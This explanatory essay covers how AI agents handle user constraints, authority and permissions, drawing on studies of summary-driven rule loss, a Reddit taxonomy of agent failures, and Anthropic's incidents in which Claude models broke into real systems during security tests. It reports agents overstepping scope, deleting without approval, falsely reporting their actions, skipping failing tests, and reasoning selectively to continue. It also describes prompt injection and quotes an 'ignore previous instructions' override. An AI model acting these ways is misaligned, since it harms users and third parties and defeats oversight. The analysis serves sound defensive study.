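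Summaries omit more constraints as a task goes on. In a second experiment, agents had to recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the agents were prompted to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These omissions can't explain why the cheating began, because in these runs it started before the first summary, while the agents still had all three rules in context.

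Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses, with summaries keeping just 17 per cent of the constraints they had planted. They mostly used smaller models and stated each constraint once, at the start of a very long history, which in some tests they had made by joining separate conversations. Salle and colleagues' figures are probably closer to what a programmer would see in practice. Even so, a user who writes "don't touch the billing folder" has roughly a one in three chance of losing that instruction at the next summary.

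Stricter wording, repetition and stating the limit late in the conversation all help a little. Wang and colleagues got a much larger improvement by having a small model read only the user's messages, list the constraints and attach the list to every summary. The lists captured more than 90 per cent of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54 per cent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 per cent. This method addresses limits that summaries leave out. For an action that the user can't allow even once, the inbox experiment is a reason to add a check in the software as well.

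### What users report

Finding out which failures people run into takes more than single incidents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way that departed from the user's expectations, and excluded general complaints, outages and tasks that were too hard for the model. They drafted categories by hand, then used a language model to suggest missing ones and label the posts. The model labelled 4,367 posts as describing at least one failure, for a total of 6,623 failures.

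The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Share of reported failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | running on without progress 15.4%; wasting resources 9.1%; stopping early 4.5% |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | instruction violation 13.0%; departure from the agreed course 11.5%; poor planning 1.8%; failure to adapt to changes 0.5% |
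| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | false reports about its own actions 10.3%, its environment 3.2%, its tools 3.1% or its references 0.8% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | unsanctioned scope expansion 7.5%; acting without asking 4.2%; bypassing security 1.3%; asking needlessly 1.2%; leaving its assigned role 0.8%; misusing sub-agents 0.6% |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | overconfidence 3.6%; agreeing with a mistaken user 1.4%; excessive flattery or apology 1.3%; overrating its own work 0.5% |
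| Exposure of information | 2.5% | a single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | a single category |

Several categories match the kinds of constraint described above. Instruction violation means breaking a stated rule about how to do the work, such as "ask before editing". Departure from the agreed course includes proposing a plan, having the user accept it, and then doing something else. An agent expands the scope when it takes on extra work or changes files outside the task, which often breaks a limit the user never thought to state. Acting without asking covers consequential or hard-to-reverse steps, such as deleting files. Deceptive optimisation can also break unstated limits, as when one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass and it marked them to be skipped.

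These percentages are shares of the failures people described, not how often agents fail. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of tasks people delegated, which nobody posting on Reddit records. People are also more likely to write about a deleted folder than an unnecessary question. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks an agent asks needlessly 100 times and breaks an instruction 20 times. If one in 100 of the needless questions and half of the broken instructions lead to a post, there will be one post about questions and ten about disobedience, although the questions were five times as common. The figures of 1.2 and 13.0 per cent are consistent with this scenario.

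The communities also lean heavily towards programming, and more than half of the posts came from two of them. In a sample that two researchers checked by hand, 95 per cent of the labels assigned were correct, but the labelling missed about a third of the failures. Mittal and colleagues present the Reddit data as a way to find what kinds of failure exist, and it suits that purpose well.

The share of adherence failures fell from 31.43 to 20.65 per cent over the 18 months, but the same caution applies to this trend, because a share can fall without any improvement. If 31 of 100 reports concern adherence one month and 31 of 150 do so later, the share drops to 20.7 per cent while the number of complaints stays the same. The share of termination and resource failures rose over the same period. Agents may have become better at following instructions, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that people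 then gave them longer tasks, with more room to waste time and money.

### The failures people expect to miss

To learn what users had experienced, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who regularly delegated tasks to agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and whether they would delegate again. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with the proportion of participants who had experienced it (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1).

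Participants tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Bypassing security controls received the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5, and was among the hard-to-notice failures, as was acting without asking. Needless questions scored only 1.93 for severity and are hard to miss. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and some raters had never experienced the failure they were rating. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so imagination may account for part of the pattern.

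There is still a practical problem behind the ratings, because users may not notice a breach in time to correct it. Users who notice one can often undo it, as one participant did by discarding all the agent's changes and making the intended fix by hand. But if an agent cancels a family's September flight without telling them, they may not find out until they reach the airport.

Participants most often proposed rewriting the instructions as a long-term fix after a failure (36 per cent of proposed fixes). People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while people who had experienced one tended to propose better instructions and more checking. Instructions are quicker to change than permissions, and they may be the only control a user has over matters of taste or method. But compaction removes prohibitions and working rules more often than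 other instructions.

### Regret without error

An agent can break a limit and still do the job well. Mittal and colleagues cite a study of "delegation regret", which is people's regret that an agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even though they consider the result a success. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw: finding a payment deadline, writing to a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The students gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each task.

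OpenClaw sent the email without showing the student a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others, and their trust fell to 3.10. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only gave advice, which the students could verify before acting on it.

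The agent had been asked to draft and send an email, so it had arguably done as it was told. One student acknowledged having asked it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text, in case they wanted to add or remove something. The agent had broken a rule about when to check with the user first. Nothing in the wording of the request indicated this rule, and it seemed obvious to the students only after the email had been sent.

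The schedule task is a clearer example of regret without error than the email. It scored 4.30 for success, yet eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file on the computer without telling them, though saving the file did no harm. The email's success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have come from how it was written. The study was small, every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once, so they can't say whether the students objected mainly because it was irreversible or because it reached another person.

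Their results do suggest a change to the rule for when an agent should ask. That rule compared the expected loss from a wrong guess, $pC$, with the cost $k$ of interrupting. If users also mind not being consulted when the guess is right, the agent should ask when

$$pC+r>k,$$

where $r$ is what it costs the user to be left out of the decision. For the refundable hotel, the expected loss was two dollars and an interruption cost five, so the agent went ahead and booked. If the user would pay four dollars to see the hotel first, the left-hand side becomes six, and the agent should ask.

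## Context, and whose instructions the agent follows

If a user has turned down three hotels because they had no lift, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the next hotel should have one. Context like this helps the agent understand an instruction and can also change which actions the instruction authorises.

The conversation so far shows what "book it" refers to. Files and emails contain facts that the user didn't think to repeat, such as the dates of a work trip. Memory, which is text the software saves and loads into later sessions, may hold standing preferences such as "always choose refundable rates". Product settings can also affect what a request authorises. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a programmer has switched on an option that applies code changes automatically, so a request to fix a fault authorises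 the agent to edit the code directly. Users may also describe the situation themselves, for example by saying "this is only a practice account".

An agent told to "Delete everything in the bookings folder and start again" should do so at once if the folder is a disposable copy for testing a travel app. If the folder is on a parent's laptop and holds the only copies of the family's tickets, the agent should make a backup or check first. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model which kind of machine it is working on, because it should behave differently on a personal computer than in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no lasting damage.

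The set of actions open to the agent therefore depends on both the instruction $i$ and the context $c$, and we can write it as $A(i,c)$. The agent has to work from its own picture of the context, $\hat{c}$, which may be wrong. It oversteps when it takes an action $a$ for which

$$a\in A(i,\hat{c})\quad\text{but}\quad a\notin A(i,c).$$

An outdated preference can cause damage, as can an instruction that the agent lost during a long task. A false statement that nothing is real can cause much more damage, because it removes most of the agent's reasons for caution at once.

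### A simulation with real systems in it

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look and said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

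Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had, "arguably reasonably", taken the real systems for simulations. Anthropic revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It found "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide the actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in its claims about what they believed.

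The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and treated later signs that it was real as evidence of a very elaborate simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for only 1 per cent of the evidence.

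That gap probably overstates the bias, since the separate copies had not seen the false briefing. A model that trusts its briefing should discount a single odd sign. Suppose the briefing leaves a 1 per cent chance that the systems are real, and a certain sign is twice as likely if they are. One such sign raises the chance to only about 2 per cent. Ten independent signs raise it to

$$\frac{0.01\times2^{10}}{0.01\times2^{10}+0.99}\approx 91\text{ per cent}.$$

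The signs in the incident weren't independent, because one good simulation could produce many of them. But trust in the briefing can't explain everything the model wrote. When researchers replayed part of the run and asked for the probability that the target was real, its answer was 5 per cent. When they then asked why it was continuing, its estimate fell to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new evidence.

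Even a 1 per cent chance matters when the possible damage is large. A 1 per cent chance of causing 100,000 dollars of damage is an expected loss of 1,000 dollars, which would justify an interruption under the rule for when to ask. The loss would also fall on someone who had not agreed to the exercise.

Further reruns tested whether better evidence that the target was real would have changed the model's behaviour. At one decision point, adding signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without those signs. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it then looked for a simulated alternative.

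Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Anthropic added different pieces of information to the transcript and measured how often the model still acted on the company's system:

| Information added | Reruns in which the model acted |
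|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct message prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining actions after the notice only read information. Evidence about permission had a large effect, while evidence that the company was real had little because the model had already accepted that. Opus 4.7 said yes in 75 per cent of samples when asked whether it had authorisation. When asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. These reruns used edited transcripts and relied on other models to grade the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

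The models also had no good way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but an error in the test software prevented it from doing so. In another incident, an internal research model searched for other targets after its own shut down. When researchers reran that moment and offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it within four turns every time.

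A false briefing can't explain all such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. In simulated versions of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

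### Whether a false premise gives authority

Anthropic could authorise the models to attack the test machines because it was running the exercise with the partner that had built those machines. It had no right to attack anyone else's machines, so it could not give an agent that right, whatever the instructions said. The break-ins were therefore unauthorised. The false briefing matters to the separate question of how much blame belongs to the people who wrote it and failed to check the connection.

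The answer changes if the false premise is about the user's own property. Suppose a user tells the agent to delete a folder, saying it is a spare copy, but it is the only copy. The user was entitled to delete the folder and clearly told the agent to do so, so the agent has the authority to delete it, even though this defeats the user's intent. If the agent can see that no other copy exists, it should stop and tell the user, who wanted the folder deleted only because they thought it was a spare.

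OpenAI tells its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. This rule covers a model that guesses, without being told, that its actions have no real effects. It would help less in the Claude incidents, where the instructions explicitly described a simulation. It would be safer for a model to apply such a description only to the systems it names and treat everything else as real.

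Anthropic thought that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Its experiments with Mythos 5 support this only in part. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns. The reminder was still in the model's context, so the drop was not caused by a summary leaving it out.

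### Who can instruct an agent

An agent may have to deal with instructions from the company that made its model, a business that built a product on the model, and the person using that product. The *Model Spec* ranks these instructions for cases where they conflict:

| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nothing in a conversation can override |
| System | Other rules and messages from OpenAI |
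| Developer | The business or programmer building on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |

OpenAI set this order in September 2025, and the update summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to it up to August 2026. Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a business sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but not full solutions. If a pupil tells it to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should continue to give hints. Users can still change a lot of the model's behaviour. OpenAI says that a user who asks the model to "roast" them can generally override its default policy against abuse.

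In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists a similar group of "principals" in this order: the company itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users. Anthropic wants Claude to put the company's specific guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. These guidelines must never conflict with the constitution as a whole, so it also limits the company's later instructions.

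OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude to set rules that outrank a user's request, partly because it expects businesses with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. But it also acknowledges that users may not know about a business's instructions, and that users and businesses may have different goals. For example, a family can leave a travel service that openly refuses to book rival hotels, but is much less likely to leave one whose agent quietly ranks those hotels lower.

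### Text the agent reads along the way

Web pages, emails, attached files, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority of their own under the *Model Spec*. A model should treat any instructions in them as information. Otherwise, anyone who published a web page could get an agent that read it to spend its user's money.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from someone with authority over it. The attack is possible because models receive instructions and data together as text and can mistake one for the other.

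An agent that treats a page as information should still take it into account, so a notice that the pool is closed in July should affect the booking. Users can also give a text authority, for example by telling an agent to follow the check-in instructions in a hotel's email. Programmers often do this implicitly when they expect a coding agent to follow the notes in a project's files. OpenAI wants its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious effects. An agent could therefore give the hotel an arrival time, but it should ask the user before sending scans of four passports.

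This rule protects users from false commands better than from false facts. Suppose a hotel falsely claims on its page that every other hotel in the bay is full. The page contains no instruction, so an agent could believe the claim and book that hotel without disobeying anyone. As with the false briefing, the agent has to check the claim against other evidence, taking more care when the action would be hard to undo.

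### The organisation or the user first

The *Model Spec* gives users some authority, but less than the business. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, by researchers at Microsoft, gives them none, because it excludes the user's request from trusted intent. Among the trusted sources, organisational policy ranks first, followed by the agent's role and then the developer's configuration. A lower source can fill a gap left by a higher one but can't permit what the higher one forbids.

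The argument for this arrangement is strongest at work. Suppose a personnel agent can open salary records to prepare payslips, and an employee asks it what a colleague earns. The agent has access to the answer and the request shows no sign of an attack, so only the agent's purpose, preparing payslips, shows that it should refuse. An employee may also be mistaken about a policy, or someone may have stolen their account. In all these cases, the records belong to the company, and the employee is supposed to use the agent for the company's work.

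The researchers tested the idea on 887 examples covering 35 agents, giving a classifier either an agent's raw configuration or a structured profile of its intended purpose. The profile raised the average score across four kinds of request from 45 to 79 per cent, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. For requests outside the agent's job but not hostile, the score rose from 8 to 76 per cent. This is good evidence that a clear statement of purpose helps software enforce that purpose. The test can't show whether the purpose is fair to the user, because it takes the organisation's intent as the standard.

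At home, the same reasoning about ownership favours the user, because the money, inbox and passport belong to the family and the agent uses them on the family's behalf. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, show why one policy can't suit every customer, using the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would block a user who wants to book through a specialist travel service, and it would still share too much for someone who never wants to send those details. A company can't solve this with a better general rule, because the two users want different things.

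A business may also want something that its customer doesn't. In one *Model Spec* example, a shop tells its agent to steer customers towards the shop's own products. Customers expect this from a shop assistant. Putting the user first must also have limits, or a customer could order a car dealer's agent to sell them a car for a dollar. But the instruction to favour the shop's products would be much harder to defend in an agent that a family had connected to its own email and credit card to compare shops. The order of authority would still allow the instruction there, though a legal duty of loyalty to the user might forbid it.

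Some tasks involve both kinds of ownership. When an employee asks an agent to book a work trip, the company can reasonably set the budget and choose the airline, since it is paying. The employee has a better claim to decide whether the agent may store their passport for next time, or tell the airline about the medical condition that makes them want an aisle seat. An agent that always favored one of them would either mishandle the employee's personal information or risk overspending the company's money.

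## Permissions: what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do

Four things are easy to confuse when a user connects an agent to an account: what the agent can technically do, what it has permission to do, what the task requires, and what the user would want. An agent that holds the password to a family's email can delete the whole inbox. The user could instead give it a credential that only lets it read messages. Booking a holiday requires less access than either, perhaps only three old messages about earlier trips. The user might not want the agent to open one of those three because it contains a doctor's explanation of why a child shouldn't fly.

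People keep ability and permission apart partly through habit and social rules. A house-sitter with a key could read the owner's letters, but knows that having the key doesn't make this acceptable. Bucci and Lu argue that software needs explicit controls to preserve the difference. Their *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, says that without working access checks and scope limits, "capability and authority collapse", and a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

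This claim is slightly too strong for language models, which often leave things alone when told to, but not always. In the staged inbox clean-ups, the model sometimes deleted emails without approval, which it could do because nothing outside the model prevented it.

Even a working permission may describe the wrong thing. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), a permission names an interface the agent can use, but authority is about the consequences of using it. The same permission to send email would let an agent ask a hotel about its lift or send four passport scans to a stranger. The paper proposes defining an agent's authority by its effects: what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes and what it spends.

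### The intersection rule

An action taken for a user should pass three tests. The user must have the right to do it, the agent's scope must cover it, and it must belong to the declared task. If $U$, $S$ and $T$ are the sets of actions that pass each test, the agent's effective authority is

$$E = U\cap S\cap T.$$

*Overlaying Governance* applies a closely related rule to company documents. In its example, Bob delegates authority to an agent for one hour. The agent can open a folder of engineering designs only while Bob is allowed to view it, the hour has not run out, and the agent has an active session in the engineering department's scope.

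Suppose a user gives an agent the task "find, book and pay for a family holiday in July". The agent can access the user's email and calendar, several travel sites, and a credit card with a 5,000-dollar limit. It can also access an airline account belonging to the user's partner, because the browser has saved the password.

| Action | User's right | Agent's scope | Declared task | Result | Would the user want it? |
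|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open last year's hotel confirmation | yes | yes | yes | allowed | yes |
| Book the calm bay for 4,800 dollars | yes | yes | yes | allowed | yes |
| Spend the partner's air miles without asking | no | yes | yes | blocked | no |
| Pay a deposit from the bank account | yes | no | yes | blocked | perhaps |
| Cancel the dentist to free the dates | yes | yes | no | blocked | no |
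| Claim a refund an airline owes the family | yes | yes | no | blocked | probably |
| Book the double room by the container port | yes | yes | yes | allowed | no |

The rule can be too strict or too loose. It blocks the refund, which the user would probably welcome, and allows the container port booking, which the user would hate. The last column depends on what the user wants, which none of the other columns records.

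The formal result in *Bounded Agents*, that a declared task can only narrow an agent's scope, has the same limit. It does not show that the declaration matches the user's intent, so it would still hold if the user forgot to mention the children and the agent booked the double room. The paper explicitly leaves open whether a permitted action is the right one.

Its experiments show that a declaration can still prevent many harmful actions. They simulated a completely compromised model by inserting a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate step. Checks against the declared task cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and of manipulative ones, such as creating an unwanted calendar event, from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. With all the paper's controls in place, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was of the same type as the actions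 the task needed. For example, if a check allows an agent to create calendar events, the agent can also create unwanted ones.

The controls also blocked useful work. The share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. These were all synthetic tests, so the drop in a real office could be larger or smaller.

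The intersection rule also judges each action alone, which misses some dangerous combinations. An agent may need to read passports and to email hotels, and together these permissions let it email the passports to anyone. *Bounded Agents* therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to each scope. When two scopes combine, the new scope has

$$P=P_1\cap P_2\quad\text{and}\quad F=F_1\cup F_2,$$

where $P$ covers the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, each compared separately, and $F$ is the set of forbidden pairs of actions. Permissions shrink to what both scopes allow, while prohibitions accumulate. With a complete list, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark. When the researcher removed a single pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of them succeeded. The protection therefore depends on somebody having thought of each dangerous combination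 in advance.

### Permissions that depend on the plan

Since the 1970s, security engineers have recommended "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. Companies mostly set permissions by role, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every new task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions each one needs. However capable the agent becomes, it cannot misuse other credentials if it never receives them.

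It is difficult to decide in advance which permissions an agent needs, because they depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), another of the foundation's drafts, gives the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, but the same permission would let it put the money into a risky investment. This agent could be given a narrower permission, such as one to pay five named companies. A narrower permission is harder to write for an agent that doesn't yet know which hotel, airline or ferry company it will pay.

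Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. Their example is an agent that prepares a report either by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger set of records to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, but the task doesn't, because the first plan would do. If $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ the permissions that plan $\pi$ needs, and $G$ the permissions already granted, the agent should look for

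$$\pi\in\Pi_q(g)\quad\text{such that}\quad A(\pi)\subseteq G.$$

If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extension or propose a more modest result. Zhou and Zhang also suggest first granting limited access for exploration. An agent booking a holiday can search travel sites without a credit card, then ask for permission to pay one hotel a stated sum. This suits agents well because they often have to start a task before they can tell what it requires.

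### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest way to give an agent access is to hand over a password. Bucci and colleagues compare this with a nightclub that admits members by secret code. A member who tells a friend the code can't later shut the friend out without changing their own code, and the club can't tell which of them came in. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation. They call it delegation only if the friend's access can be revoked separately and the club can tell who made each visit.

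*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for the internet. It extends OAuth, the protocol that lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password, by describing how a program can exchange one token, a piece of data that carries access rights, for another. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so any service that receives it cannot distinguish the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies the user as its subject and the agent as the current actor.

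The standard allows an impersonation token to be limited in scope, in time or to a single use, so an agent that impersonates a person need not have unlimited access. A travel site could stop such an agent from spending over 5,000 dollars while still identifying it as the parent. The site would therefore have no reason to apply different rules to software, and its records would show that the parent had made the booking personally.

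Developers often resort to impersonation because older systems make delegation awkward. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that access passes in one step from an application to a service. When developers use it unchanged for agents, they end up either letting the agent reuse the user's own token or issuing a broad, long-lasting key. Extensions address parts of this problem. CIBA, for example, lets an agent start a request on one device and the user approve it on another.

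### A credential for the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-token credential that would let a website identify both the agent and its user. The user first logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token describing the user. The user then registers the agent, which receives its own token. This token can include technical information, such as what the agent cannot do. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and how to check whether the user has revoked them.

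Information about an agent's limitations can matter as much as information about its permissions. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs into a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and gives it all the records, including a video the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have asked a person to review the video.

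South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which lists what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which lists the files, accounts and tools it may use. They recommend building on resource scoping because resources are usually separate items that software can list and check, whereas a task such as "arrange a relaxing holiday" has no clear boundary. Plain-language limits are convenient but too imprecise to enforce on their own. In their proposed workflow, the user writes "let the agent use the project folders but not the financial ones", a language model converts this into formal rules, and the user checks the rules before they take effect. They leave testing how reliably models make that conversion to future work.

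A credential can permit more than the user approved, even when the system has recorded the user's rules correctly. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves sending a particular summary to Alice. The system records the approval accurately, then issues a credential that lets the agent send any mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would let the agent write to Bob. To prevent this, the credentials must allow only effects the user approved. A credential can usually include a spending limit because a payment service can check a number, but it may not be able to include a rule such as "only to hotels we have stayed at".

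### The confused deputy

A program is a "confused deputy" when someone else gets it to misuse its legitimate authority. Bucci and colleagues explain the problem with a compiler, a program that turns source code into a working application. Bob's compiler service runs with his permissions, which let it write to a log file that stores billing records. Alice may read this file but not change it. She asks the service to compile her code and save the output to the log file, and the service overwrites the billing records. Bob's permissions allowed the service to write to the file, but nobody checked whether Alice had permission to do so.

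The remedy is to make the person who names a resource also supply the permission to use it. Alice would have to send the service a credential for writing to the log file, and she doesn't have one.

Agents are unusually exposed to this problem because they take directions from text. When a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions to book the most expensive suite, the page's author is in Alice's position and the agent, with access to the user's card, is in the compiler's. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this "confused deputy 2.0" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*. No access control fails, because the agent is permitted to make payments and the attacker changes what it does with that permission.

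Something similar can happen when an agent serves the public. Michael and Roesner cite a 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The bot presumably had powers over accounts that the hackers lacked. A support agent should therefore act with the rights of the customer it is talking to (the first term of the intersection rule), not with all the powers the company gives it.

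Alice's remedy only partly works for a holiday agent. If the user approves a payment to a named hotel, a credential restricted to that hotel prevents the agent from paying a fake invoice from anyone else. But if the agent finds the hotel itself, it gets the hotel's name from the same untrusted text that may contain the attack. Someone or something outside that text has to confirm the name before the credential can protect the money.

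### Passing work to other agents

A holiday agent may pass the airport transfer to another agent, which needs the flight number and perhaps 100 dollars, but not the family's email. Tomašev and colleagues call this narrowing "privilege attenuation" and say that an agent must never pass on its full set of authorities. *Bounded Agents* expresses it as

$$S(p_i)=S(p_{i-1})\sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i),$$

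where $S(p_i)$ is the scope of the $i$th party in the chain, $S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$ is the scope that its role allows, and $\sqcap$ combines scopes in the way described above. It follows that the damage a compromised agent can do never grows from one step to the next, though it may stay the same. The system outside the agents has to do this calculation, since an agent that set its own limits could leave them wide.

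Under RFC 8693, a token can record a chain of delegation, for example by naming the airport transfer agent as the current actor and the holiday agent as an earlier one. However, services must treat the earlier actors as information only and ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. A car company could see that a request came through an agent it had banned, but under the standard it could not refuse the request for that reason. According to *AI Identity*, no widely used token format carries a chain of delegation that a service can verify cryptographically.

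Narrowing each agent's scope doesn't protect a shared limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. Similarly, a holiday agent with a 5,000-dollar budget could give a flight agent and a hotel agent permission to spend 5,000 dollars each, and they could spend 10,000 in total. Giving each a fixed 2,500 dollars would keep the total within budget, but it would rule out an 1,800-dollar flight with a 3,000-dollar hotel, which together cost 4,800.

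A better method is for both agents to reserve money from one account before spending it. If $s_i$ is what agent $i$ has spent, $r_i$ what it has reserved and $B$ the budget, the system must ensure that

$$\sum_i (s_i+r_i)\le B.$$

It has to check the balance and make the reservation in a single step, or two agents could reserve the last 1,000 dollars at the same moment.

A user might want to forbid an agent from passing work on at all. *Overlaying Governance* offers a limit on the length of the delegation chain, and setting it to zero prevents onward delegation. Bucci and colleagues consider such bans counterproductive because an agent that can't delegate a narrow permission may instead share its whole credential or relay another program's requests as its own. The records then no longer show who did what. Their objection is convincing for an agent that holds its own credentials. It is weaker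 if the credentials stay in a vault outside the agent's reach, as *AI Identity* also describes. The agent would then have no credentials to share, though it could still relay requests.

### Authority that goes out of date

A permission can be valid when the user grants it and no longer justified when the agent uses it. Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". The foundation's threat model describes a version called "ghost execution", in which an agent's credentials still work after the purpose behind them has ended. Suppose an agent books the hotel in March and keeps its access to the card. In May it finds a slightly better hotel and books that too. The card is valid and the payment is within the limit, but the task ended in March.

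An expiry date on a permission limits the damage. So does checking the permission at each action instead of only at login, and refusing by default if the system can't complete the check. Bucci and Lu want the same default during a network outage. The threat model allows exceptions where refusing could be more dangerous than continuing, as in emergency access, if designers choose and justify them beforehand.

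Revoking a token often has less effect than users would expect. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two, and revoking the first doesn't automatically revoke the second. If a user withdraws the holiday agent's token, the one the transfer agent got in exchange may keep working until it expires. With a one-hour token and no further checks, a user who revokes access after ten minutes could wait another 50 minutes for it to end. A one-minute token would cut the wait to less than a minute, but the agent would have to renew it 60 times as often.

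Some delay is unavoidable, because a user may revoke a permission while the agent is using it. Zhou and Zhang add that the effect of revocation depends on how far an action has gone. Revocation can stop the agent from reading more emails, but it can't take back a passport number already sent to a hotel. Only the payment service can stop a payment the agent has already submitted.

The hardest case is a request that times out, because the agent then doesn't know whether the payment went through. Ordinary payment software repeats the request with the same identifier so the service can recognise a duplicate. An agent might instead book the room through another website, where the request looks new, and the family may pay twice. The system should therefore assume the first payment may have gone through, and keep the money reserved until the service confirms whether it did.

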